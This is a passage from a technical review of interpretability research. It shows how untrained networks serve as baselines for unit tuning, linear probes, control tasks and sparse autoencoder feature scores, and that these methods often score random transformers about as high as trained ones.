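Linear readouts recovered location, direction and distance to the nearest wall far better than chance, even from untrained networks. In VGG-16, removing the units with the strongest place, direction or border tuning hurt the readout no more than removing the same number of randomly chosen units. Luo and colleagues concluded that these cell types may be an inevitable by-product of any complex system and may have no special role in navigation.

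The journal eLife called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important but the direct evidence incomplete. Three reviewers raised objections in reports published with the paper. One suspected that distinctive features on the walls were driving the tuning. Another noted that the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a specific angle, while many border cells in animals respond regardless of direction. Few place units responded regardless of direction, and the examples were more weakly tuned than real place cells. The study also didn't include grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across a room. The most general objection was that researchers must compare the brain data with the control quantitatively, not just show that a control exists.

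Luo and colleagues replied that they had offered a null model, not a model of the brain, and planned to test blurred images and other rooms. Their result shows that loose criteria can't identify a spatial system. They didn't compare real place cells with random units, so they haven't shown that the real cells are no better tuned.

Later work looks at properties beyond tuning. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a trained network whose place-like units remap, meaning that their fields change between environments, as in animals. Remapping would also need an untrained baseline, since a random unit driven by vision would probably have different fields in a room that looks different. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reviews evidence that the type of unit depends on the task. Networks trained to track their position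 from their own movements develop grid-like units, while networks trained to reproduce sensory input develop place-like ones. This dependence on the task is better evidence of learning than the presence of place-like units alone.

### What training changes

Training can improve tuning even as it reduces the number of tuned units. In Nasr and Nieder's study, the average responses of number units were much more variable in the untrained network than in the trained one, with standard errors of 0.35 and 0.043. More of the untrained units had their peak response at one end of the range, which suggests that many units' responses rose or fell steadily with number.

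For faces, the effect depends on the training images. Baek and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity as

FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to other objects) / √[(σ²_face + σ²_other)/2],

where the σ² terms are the variances of the two sets of responses. A value of 1 means that the averages differ by one typical standard deviation. Untrained units had an average index close to that of monkey face cells, although the two distributions differed. Training on ordinary ImageNet lowered the index, and so did training on a version without recognizable faces. Adding a category of faces raised it and improved face detection, although there were still fewer face units than before training. The added faces came from the study's own images, so part of the improvement may reflect familiarity with them.

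The evidence is mixed on whether untrained networks tolerate changes in how an object appears. Baek and colleagues found some untrained units that responded to faces across changes in size, position and viewpoint, and *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) extends this work to other objects. In *Challenging the Classical View* (2023), a readout from an untrained network learned to name facial expressions from two viewpoints, but was right only about 16 percent of the time when tested on a third, which is close to chance. Random features may be enough to tell faces from other objects in many positions, but not to tell one facial expression from another.

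### Tuned units as evidence of convergence

If two trained networks both contain face units, they may have learned the same feature, or each may have kept a type of unit that already exists in networks with random weights. Counting the units doesn't show which happened. For example, the share of number units is 9.6% in the trained network and 12.8% in the untrained one. The difference is −3.2 percentage points, which can't be the amount of number tuning that the network learned.

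Correlating the units' activations across the two networks is more informative, but selection also affects the correlation. Take two face units whose average responses to faces and to other objects differ by d standard deviations, and suppose they otherwise vary independently. If half the test images are faces, the units' correlation is

(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4),

which is 0.2 for d = 1 and 0.5 for d = 2. The shared label alone produces this correlation. To find out whether the units have more in common, researchers can compute the correlation among the face images only, where the difference between faces and other objects no longer contributes.

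Features that rarely appear in untrained networks are more useful for testing convergence. Baek and colleagues found no selective units for 961 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in untrained networks. If two trained networks both had units selective for one of these categories, random initialization would be an unlikely explanation. Training on the same category labels could still explain the match, so a match between networks trained on different tasks or different images would be stronger evidence of convergence.

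## What can a probe read out of an untrained network?

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations, such as the face classifier that Baek and colleagues trained on the activations of a random network. It can read out a property from many units together even when no single unit represents that property well. Researchers use probes most often on language models, to test for things like grammar. Probes recover much of the information about parts of speech even from untrained networks, so recovering it from several separately trained models does not by itself show that all the models learned it.

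### What a probe's accuracy measures

To probe for parts of speech, researchers start with text in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run the text through the network without changing its weights and record its representation h of each word. Then they train a separate classifier to predict the mark from h. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b),

where the matrix A has one row of weights for each label, b adds a constant for each label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in new sentences. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead, which can also combine the entries of h in nonlinear ways.

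A probe's high accuracy can come from the network or from the probe itself. The network may have grouped nouns separately from verbs, so the probe only has to find the dividing line. Or the network's representation may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its own training data that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the extreme case, in which a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

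### Early results with untrained text encoders

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) measured how much training adds to what a probe can read out. It used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Some were trained on 63 million sentences to predict the next or the previous word. Others had entirely random weights, including the word vectors. Probes with 1,000 hidden units predicted each word's part of speech (45 options) and its supertag (1,327 options), which describes how the word combines with others in the sentence. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on a standard collection of newspaper text, then again on 1 percent of its sentences.

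| Percent correct | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all probe data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer (two seeds) | 93.7, 93.8 | 74.5, 74.5 | 85.4, 85.3 | 60.9, 62.0 |
| Trained language model, better layer | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

A baseline that gives every word its most frequent part-of-speech tag is right 89.9 percent of the time. With all the probe data, the untrained encoder improves on this by 3.8 points and the trained language model by 7.0, so more than half of the language model's advantage over the baseline is available without training the encoder. The remaining 3.2 points still matter because they halve the error rate, from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

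With 1 percent of the data, the gap between the two encoders grows to 20 points, and the untrained encoder does worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorizes combinations of neighboring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbors. The untrained encoders did better at this than every trained one, so the trained encoders' lead in tagging can't come from preserving more information about which words are nearby.

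Equal probe accuracy in two trained networks is weak evidence that both learned the property in training. The two untrained encoders, which have different seeds, also score within 0.1 points of each other when the probes are trained on all the data. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that two networks represent the property in the same way, since each network gets its own probe. Even the location of the information can come from the architecture. In most of the trained encoders, probes predicted parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second, and the same was true of the untrained ones.

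In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed sentence representations for ten properties, training each probe on 100,000 sentences. One of their encoders is a two-layer LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's highest value across the words. The table compares an untrained version of this encoder with one trained to translate English into French, and with a plain average of the word vectors.

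| Property of the sentence | Most frequent answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether one word has been swapped for an odd one | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
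| Sequence of its main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

Learning to translate made the words much harder to recover and had almost no effect on tense. It helped with the object's number and the order of phrases, which depend more on sentence structure. The untrained LSTM detected swapped words as well as the trained one, which is puzzling because averaged word vectors were close to chance. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to some bias of the architecture that they couldn't identify. In a sample where about half the sentences were altered, the probe judged too many to be altered (83 percent), while people judged too few (38 percent).

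How much training raises the score also depends on the architecture. A probe for the sequence of phrases scored 47.5 percent on an untrained convolutional encoder and 77.6 percent after the encoder learned to translate. The two architectures' scores were 24 points apart before training and about 4 points apart afterward. Here the untrained baseline strengthens the case for convergence, because the architectures alone would have left the scores far apart.

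In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested random encoders on practical tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They combined pretrained word vectors using random projections, random LSTMs and another kind of random recurrent network, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large set of labeled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. This comparison somewhat favors the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela chose the best of three designs for each task and SkipThought used older word vectors.

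Part of the random encoders' success comes from the size of their representations. Averaging 300-entry word vectors gave 81.5 percent accuracy at classifying questions by type. Randomly projecting the same vectors to 4,096 entries before pooling them raised this to 88.8 percent. A larger representation gives the classifier more weights to fit, so an untrained baseline needs as many entries as the trained representation it is compared with.

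### Baselines that keep trained word vectors

Many baselines that researchers call untrained are only partly untrained. Wieting and Kiela, like Conneau and colleagues, used word vectors that other models had learned from large amounts of text, whereas Zhang and Bowman gave their random LSTMs random word vectors. Learned vectors already carry information about tense, number and meaning, so a comparison with baselines that use them measures only what training the encoder adds to them, which is less than what training adds overall.

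Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m for spatial location and compared it with versions that kept the trained word vectors but randomized the layers above them. The trained model's last layers beat the randomized versions by a statistically significant margin. However, the word vectors already held some spatial information, and the random layers made it harder for a linear probe to recover. Part of the trained model's lead may therefore come from preserving that information, and the comparison doesn't show how much geography the model as a whole learned.

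Méloux and colleagues also turn the comparison into a significance test. They train the same probe on B randomized networks and compute

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With B randomized networks, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), even if the trained network outscores all of them, so a result at the 0.01 level requires at least 99 randomized networks. The test measures how surprising the trained network's score would be for a random network, but only for the kind of randomization the researcher chose.

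### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested the probe itself, using what they call a control task. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked a part of speech at random and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "table" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

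They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words. On its first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random tags right, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe can memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed that accuracy (97.2 percent) but raised the selectivity to 16.6.

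A control task, which changes the labels instead of the network, can lead to a different conclusion from an untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang also probed a random LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3 percent accuracy on the random LSTM and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and only 20.6 on the random LSTM. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second layer makes word identity harder to read, so the probe must be relying on something that emerged in training.

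This inference is reasonable, but the random LSTM's score of 20.6 also shows that a layer can have high selectivity without being trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The representation may encode it, but the encoding can come from the word vectors, which only an untrained baseline would reveal.

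*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the model, scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels. That score would usually be read as making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results support the objection. The same linear probe predicted 75.7 percent of the random tags correctly from the random LSTM and 65.2 percent from ELMo's second layer, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

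Researchers still adapt control tasks to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't test how well probes would do on an untrained model.

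### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the probe but replaces accuracy with a measure of effort, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the network's representations, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in as few bits as possible. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 0.014 bits for 0.99.

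The receiver starts without a trained probe, so the total number of bits sent has to include those needed to learn one. In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe. With 45 parts of speech, each of these labels takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far, with blocks ending at 0.2 percent, 0.4 percent and so on up to the full set. The total message is short only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. A second version counts the information in the probe's weights directly, and the two versions agree closely.

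On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5 percent of the real tags and 91.9 percent of the random tags right. The difference was much clearer in description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, which was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the random tags still had a longer description length, 302 kilobits compared with 173.

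Description length alone doesn't separate what a network learned from what it started with, so researchers still need an untrained baseline. They can compute description length for both trained and untrained networks, and it should separate the two better than accuracy does. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the untrained encoder lagged the trained one by 20 points when probe data was scarce, so its labels would take more bits to send in the early blocks.

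### Why flexible readouts weaken the comparison

If a network gives every input a different representation, then some function maps every representation to the correct label, because each representation corresponds to only one input. This is true for any labels, and for untrained networks as well as trained ones. As probes become more flexible and have more data, their accuracy on both networks rises toward the same ceiling, and the difference in accuracy due to training disappears.

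Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on. The probes did better on ELMo's first layer than on the random LSTM, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points with the simplest probe to 6.0 points with a probe that had a hidden layer.

However, a probe that is too simple can miss information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which researchers found a nonlinear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labeling each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move instead of by its color. The original labels had made the representation look more complicated than it was.

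The problem remains when researchers test how a network uses its information. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and check whether changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. They run the network on two inputs, transform the internal states with an invertible function called an alignment map, and copy the part assigned to the variable from one state into the other. Then they reverse the transformation and let the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and researchers train the map to maximize it.

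In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that its layers keep different inputs distinct, and that some internal state can produce each output. Random networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the paper's experiments, though, a flexible nonlinear map scored over 80 percent on a small random network. The task was to tell whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, meaning both matching or both mismatched.

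The same thing happened with language models. In a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were at the bar, and Ben gave the mango to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and models of every size scored 100 percent with random weights. The two smallest models never learn the task, and they scored lower after training than before. If the score showed that a model implements the algorithm, this drop would mean that training had removed the algorithm from them.

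More likely, the map itself supplies the algorithm. A random transformer almost certainly gives different sentences different internal states, so a flexible map can compute the order of the names from the state. It can also produce a state that the remaining random layers turn into the required name. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, and the maps they tested scored low on names that hadn't appeared in training. With a linear map, the score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as one would expect if the method were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues have no principled argument for restricting the map to linear functions, and they think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

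### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave small transformers random weights and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. Models with two layers and a width of 1,024 reached 100 percent accuracy on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding a value mentioned earlier in a sequence, and checking whether parentheses balance.

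Training only the output layer, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to the last layer, worked much less well. Accuracy was 0.4 percent on new modular sums and 17.7 percent at finding the earlier value. The untrained transformer's ordinary representations therefore don't contain the answers in a form a linear readout can use. The trained embeddings place the inputs in a small part of the space of possible activations, where the random layers happen to compute something useful. This is why width matters. At a width of 16, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for a fully trained model of the same width.

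The solutions also resembled those of fully trained models. For modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers formed circles, as they do after ordinary training. For finding an earlier value, attention followed a pattern known from trained language models, in which one head connects each value to its marker and a later head uses that link to retrieve the value. Because random middle layers can be enough when the embeddings adapt to them, finding these structures in two trained transformers doesn't show that training built the same circuit in their middle layers.

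The approach stops working when a task requires the model to store many facts. On a table of random associations, random transformers with trained embeddings memorized 4.5 percent of the entries, while fully trained ones memorized 80.5 percent. The random models had fewer adjustable weights, but they also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 produced mostly grammatical sentences, but its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. It did about as well as a fully trained model of width 32.

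## Do sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in random transformers?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose and label a property in advance. It breaks a network's activations down into a large set of directions, and researchers then work out which inputs activate each one. In trained language models, many directions have simple descriptions, such as "DNA sequences" or "Hebrew text". SAEs trained on random transformers also produce many directions with simple descriptions, and these score about as high on the usual metrics, so a simple description is not enough to show that the model learned the feature.

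### How an SAE works

Individual units in language models are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer can do this if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time.

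An SAE tries to recover those directions. From a layer's activations x for one token, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and each column of W_d is the direction that this latent contributes to x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x. There are many more latents than units. Bricken and colleagues mainly used 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 units. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimize

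‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes activity, so that most latents stay at zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k most active latents for each token.

An SAE will work well on any activations that are roughly sums of a few recurring directions. Its objective doesn't depend on how the network uses those activations or whether the network can perform any task.

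### How a language model scores the latents

SAEs can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used pipeline that interprets them with language models. The pipeline records where each latent is active in a sample of 10 million tokens. It then gives a language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and the model writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

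One form of the prediction task is detection, in which the scoring model sees a whole passage and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in it. Another is fuzzing, in which some tokens are marked and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. For a latent that responds to "trainers", marking that word would be right and marking the word before it would be wrong. Researchers often summarize the answers as an AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

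### The same scores for trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this pipeline to random networks. They posted the work in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which shifts the emphasis from SAEs to the scores. The later version states that the result doesn't mean SAEs miss what trained models have learned.

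The experiment used Pythia models of five sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each size came in five versions.

| Version | Word vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, word vectors kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
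| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

Heap and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension of the layer's representation. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them.

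Fuzzing and detection scores were each similar across the trained model and the three random versions at every size. Fuzzing scores rose with model size in all four. Only the noise control did much worse. The random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control in explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces) and in the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations. The re-randomized models were closer to the trained one than the step-0 model was, probably because they keep the trained weights' overall size.

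Researchers often evaluate an SAE by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. A random model predicts text very badly with either set of activations, so this measure is meaningful only for the trained model and can't be used to compare the two.

Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave qualitatively the same results for the 70-million and 410-million models. Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately tiny SAE on the 1-billion model, with 2 latents per entry and k = 4. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal SAEs did, but its latents scored similarly. A high average score is therefore weak evidence even that the SAE is good.

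The noise control keeps all the trained weights above the word vectors, so it is not an untrained network. It lacks a stable link between a token and its vector, which all three random versions have, even where the vectors themselves are random. The gap between the random versions and the control suggests that much of the score comes from token identity.

### Token entropy

To test whether the random models' latents were simpler, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over the vocabulary. They took the passages that activate a latent most and added up its activation on each distinct token. If pₜ is token t's share of the total, the entropy in bits is

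H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that activates on only one token has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0 bits. If its activation is spread equally over eight tokens, each token has p = 1/8 and contributes (1/8) × 3 bits, so the entropy is 3 bits. If half the activation is on one token and the rest is divided equally among four others, the entropy is 2 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. In every layer of the random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a handful of tokens. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which examined 3.5 million latents in five models, found that such latents are concentrated in the first layer. By this measure, the deep layers of a random transformer resemble the first layer of a trained one.

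In the published examples, one latent in the 6.9-billion-parameter step-0 model activates most strongly on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A latent in layer 20 of a re-randomized model responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as a latent for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept but has little to do with the text that activates it. By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model is active on "Development", and sometimes "Authority", in passages about economic development.

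High entropy alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents were active on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions predicted their activity poorly. Plotting entropy against fuzzing score for individual latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model separated the versions much better. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

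Low token entropy doesn't prove that a latent is unlearned either. In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing has a token entropy near zero, but the network must use the surrounding words to activate it. A latent that responds to every "the" also has a token entropy near zero, so this measure can't be used to distinguish the two.

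Single-token latents are a particular problem for universality claims. The units of two untrained networks are uncorrelated on average, but SAEs trained on those networks could each contain a latent for the token "trainers". These two latents would correlate strongly because they are active in the same places, even though neither network has learned anything. An untrained baseline is therefore even more important when matching SAE latents across networks than when matching units.

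### Two explanations for the sparse structure

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs find interpretable features in random transformers. The input may already be in superposition, which the random layers preserve. Or the random layers may make activations sparser, even when the input is not in superposition.

A linear layer preserves superposition for the same reason that a random projection does. If the columns of D are the features' directions and z lists the features' strengths, most of them near zero, then the input is x = Dz. A layer with weight matrix W outputs Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so the directions an SAE has to recover are the columns of WD instead of those of D.

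To include nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five features active on average. They passed this data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a random network with one hidden ReLU layer. SAEs trained on the artificial inputs recovered the 512 directions almost perfectly when they had enough latents and a well-chosen sparsity penalty. The true directions are unknown for the network's outputs, so the researchers compared how sparse an SAE trained on them could be while explaining a given share of the variance.

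Before passing through the random network, the data with features could be reconstructed much more sparsely than the noise. Afterward, the difference was small because the noise had become almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely, which supports the second explanation. The result was similar for real word vectors from GloVe, a standard collection. They were only somewhat sparser than matched noise, and both became sparser after passing through a random network.

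Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers, and each may account for a different part of the result. Random layers can create sparsity that allows good reconstructions from any input, which could explain the reconstruction scores. This sparsity can't easily explain the accurate descriptions, because they require latents that respond to something in the text. Information about the text has to come from the input, and the obvious source is the fixed vector for each token.

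### Two comparisons that separated trained from random networks

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a random control on a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix, as Jang and colleagues had done with AlexNet, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them.

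The automated scores, by contrast, had a higher median for the randomized model than for the trained one. A language model predicted each latent's activations from its description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bricken and colleagues found the reason by separating out the single-token latents, those with the same most active token in all 20 of their strongest examples. These latents were easy to describe and predict, and they made up a larger share of the randomized model's latents, which raised its median. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher, while the randomized model's latents scored about as well as ordinary, hard-to-interpret units.

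A human rater preferred the trained model's latents, but part of that preference was built into the rating scale. Three of its 14 points depended on whether a latent raises the probability of next tokens that fit its description, and a randomized model gets none of them. A language model given the descriptions identified the tokens a latent promotes with a median accuracy of 74 percent for the trained model and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for the randomized model. This test is useful because the SAE isn't trained on the part of the network that turns activations into predictions. Structure in the text can make a latent's activity easy to describe without giving the latent a matching effect on the output.

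Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used no written descriptions in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They studied small GPT models trained on 16 million human chess games or 20 million random Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but researchers can compute the board at every move. They can therefore list in advance the features a good SAE should find, such as "there is a knight on f3". For piece positions, the list has 768 entries in chess and 128 in Othello.

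The first measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the latent that best predicts each entry, averaged over all entries. The F1 score combines how often a latent is right when active with the share of true cases it catches. The second measure, board reconstruction, takes only the latents that are right at least 95 percent of the time for some entry in 1,000 games and tests how well they together recover the board in 1,000 other games.

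| Game and measure | SAE on random GPT | SAE on trained GPT | Probe on trained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction separates the two networks almost completely. Coverage separates them less clearly, especially in Othello, where the random network gets about half the trained network's score. Coverage uses the best of thousands of latents for each entry, and even a useless predictor can have a respectable F1 score. For example, always predicting yes gives an F1 score of 0.33 for a property that is true in 20 percent of positions. The 95 percent requirement excludes such predictors.

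The board-game result fits the explanation based on token identity. A single move doesn't determine where all the pieces are, so a latent that recognizes one token can't identify the board state well. The network has to combine many moves, and a random transformer hasn't been trained to do that usefully. But the table doesn't include a probe on the random GPT, so we can't tell whether its activations lack the board information or contain it in a form the SAE misses.

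### How much of the result comes from the scoring

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that the scoring method produced much of the similarity, because it favors a kind of latent that is common in random networks. Paulo and colleagues noted in 2024 that a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can still score well on fuzzing. They expected such descriptions to do worse on detection, particularly for common tokens. Bricken and colleagues' results support the reply, because single-token latents raised their randomized model's score under a third scoring method.

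But switching to detection doesn't remove the problem, because Heap and colleagues found similar detection scores too. This is probably because detection penalizes token-only descriptions mainly when the word is common. For example, many passages contain "the" without activating a latent for its mathematical uses. But "trainers" is rare, so checking whether a passage contains it is nearly enough to tell whether a latent that responds to it is active.

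More recent work gives another reason to distrust fuzzing. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They calculated what share of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents. When they only reworded the descriptions of latents from Pythia-160M, this share was 0.82 for detection but 0.24 for fuzzing. When they drew new example passages, it was low for both, at 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing.

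These findings concern individual latents in trained networks. Average scores were much steadier, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Noise of this kind therefore can't be the main reason that trained and random networks have similar averages. The better explanation is that a latent for one word counts as much toward the average as a latent for an abstract idea.

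### Random baselines for the SAE itself

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) kept the language models fully trained and randomized parts of the SAE. People often cite this study together with the work of Heap and colleagues, who used random networks to test whether a score requires the network to have learned anything. Partly randomizing the SAE instead tests whether the score requires the SAE to have found the right directions.

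Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder still learns when each latent should be active. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and training sets only the latent's threshold and direction. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text.

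The main comparison on each measure is between the ordinary SAE and the best restricted one. They scored 0.90 and 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions. The table gives three other measures for one type of SAE, using the better random starting values for each restricted version. In the probing test, a classifier predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most relevant latent. In the editing test, researchers swap latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

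| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

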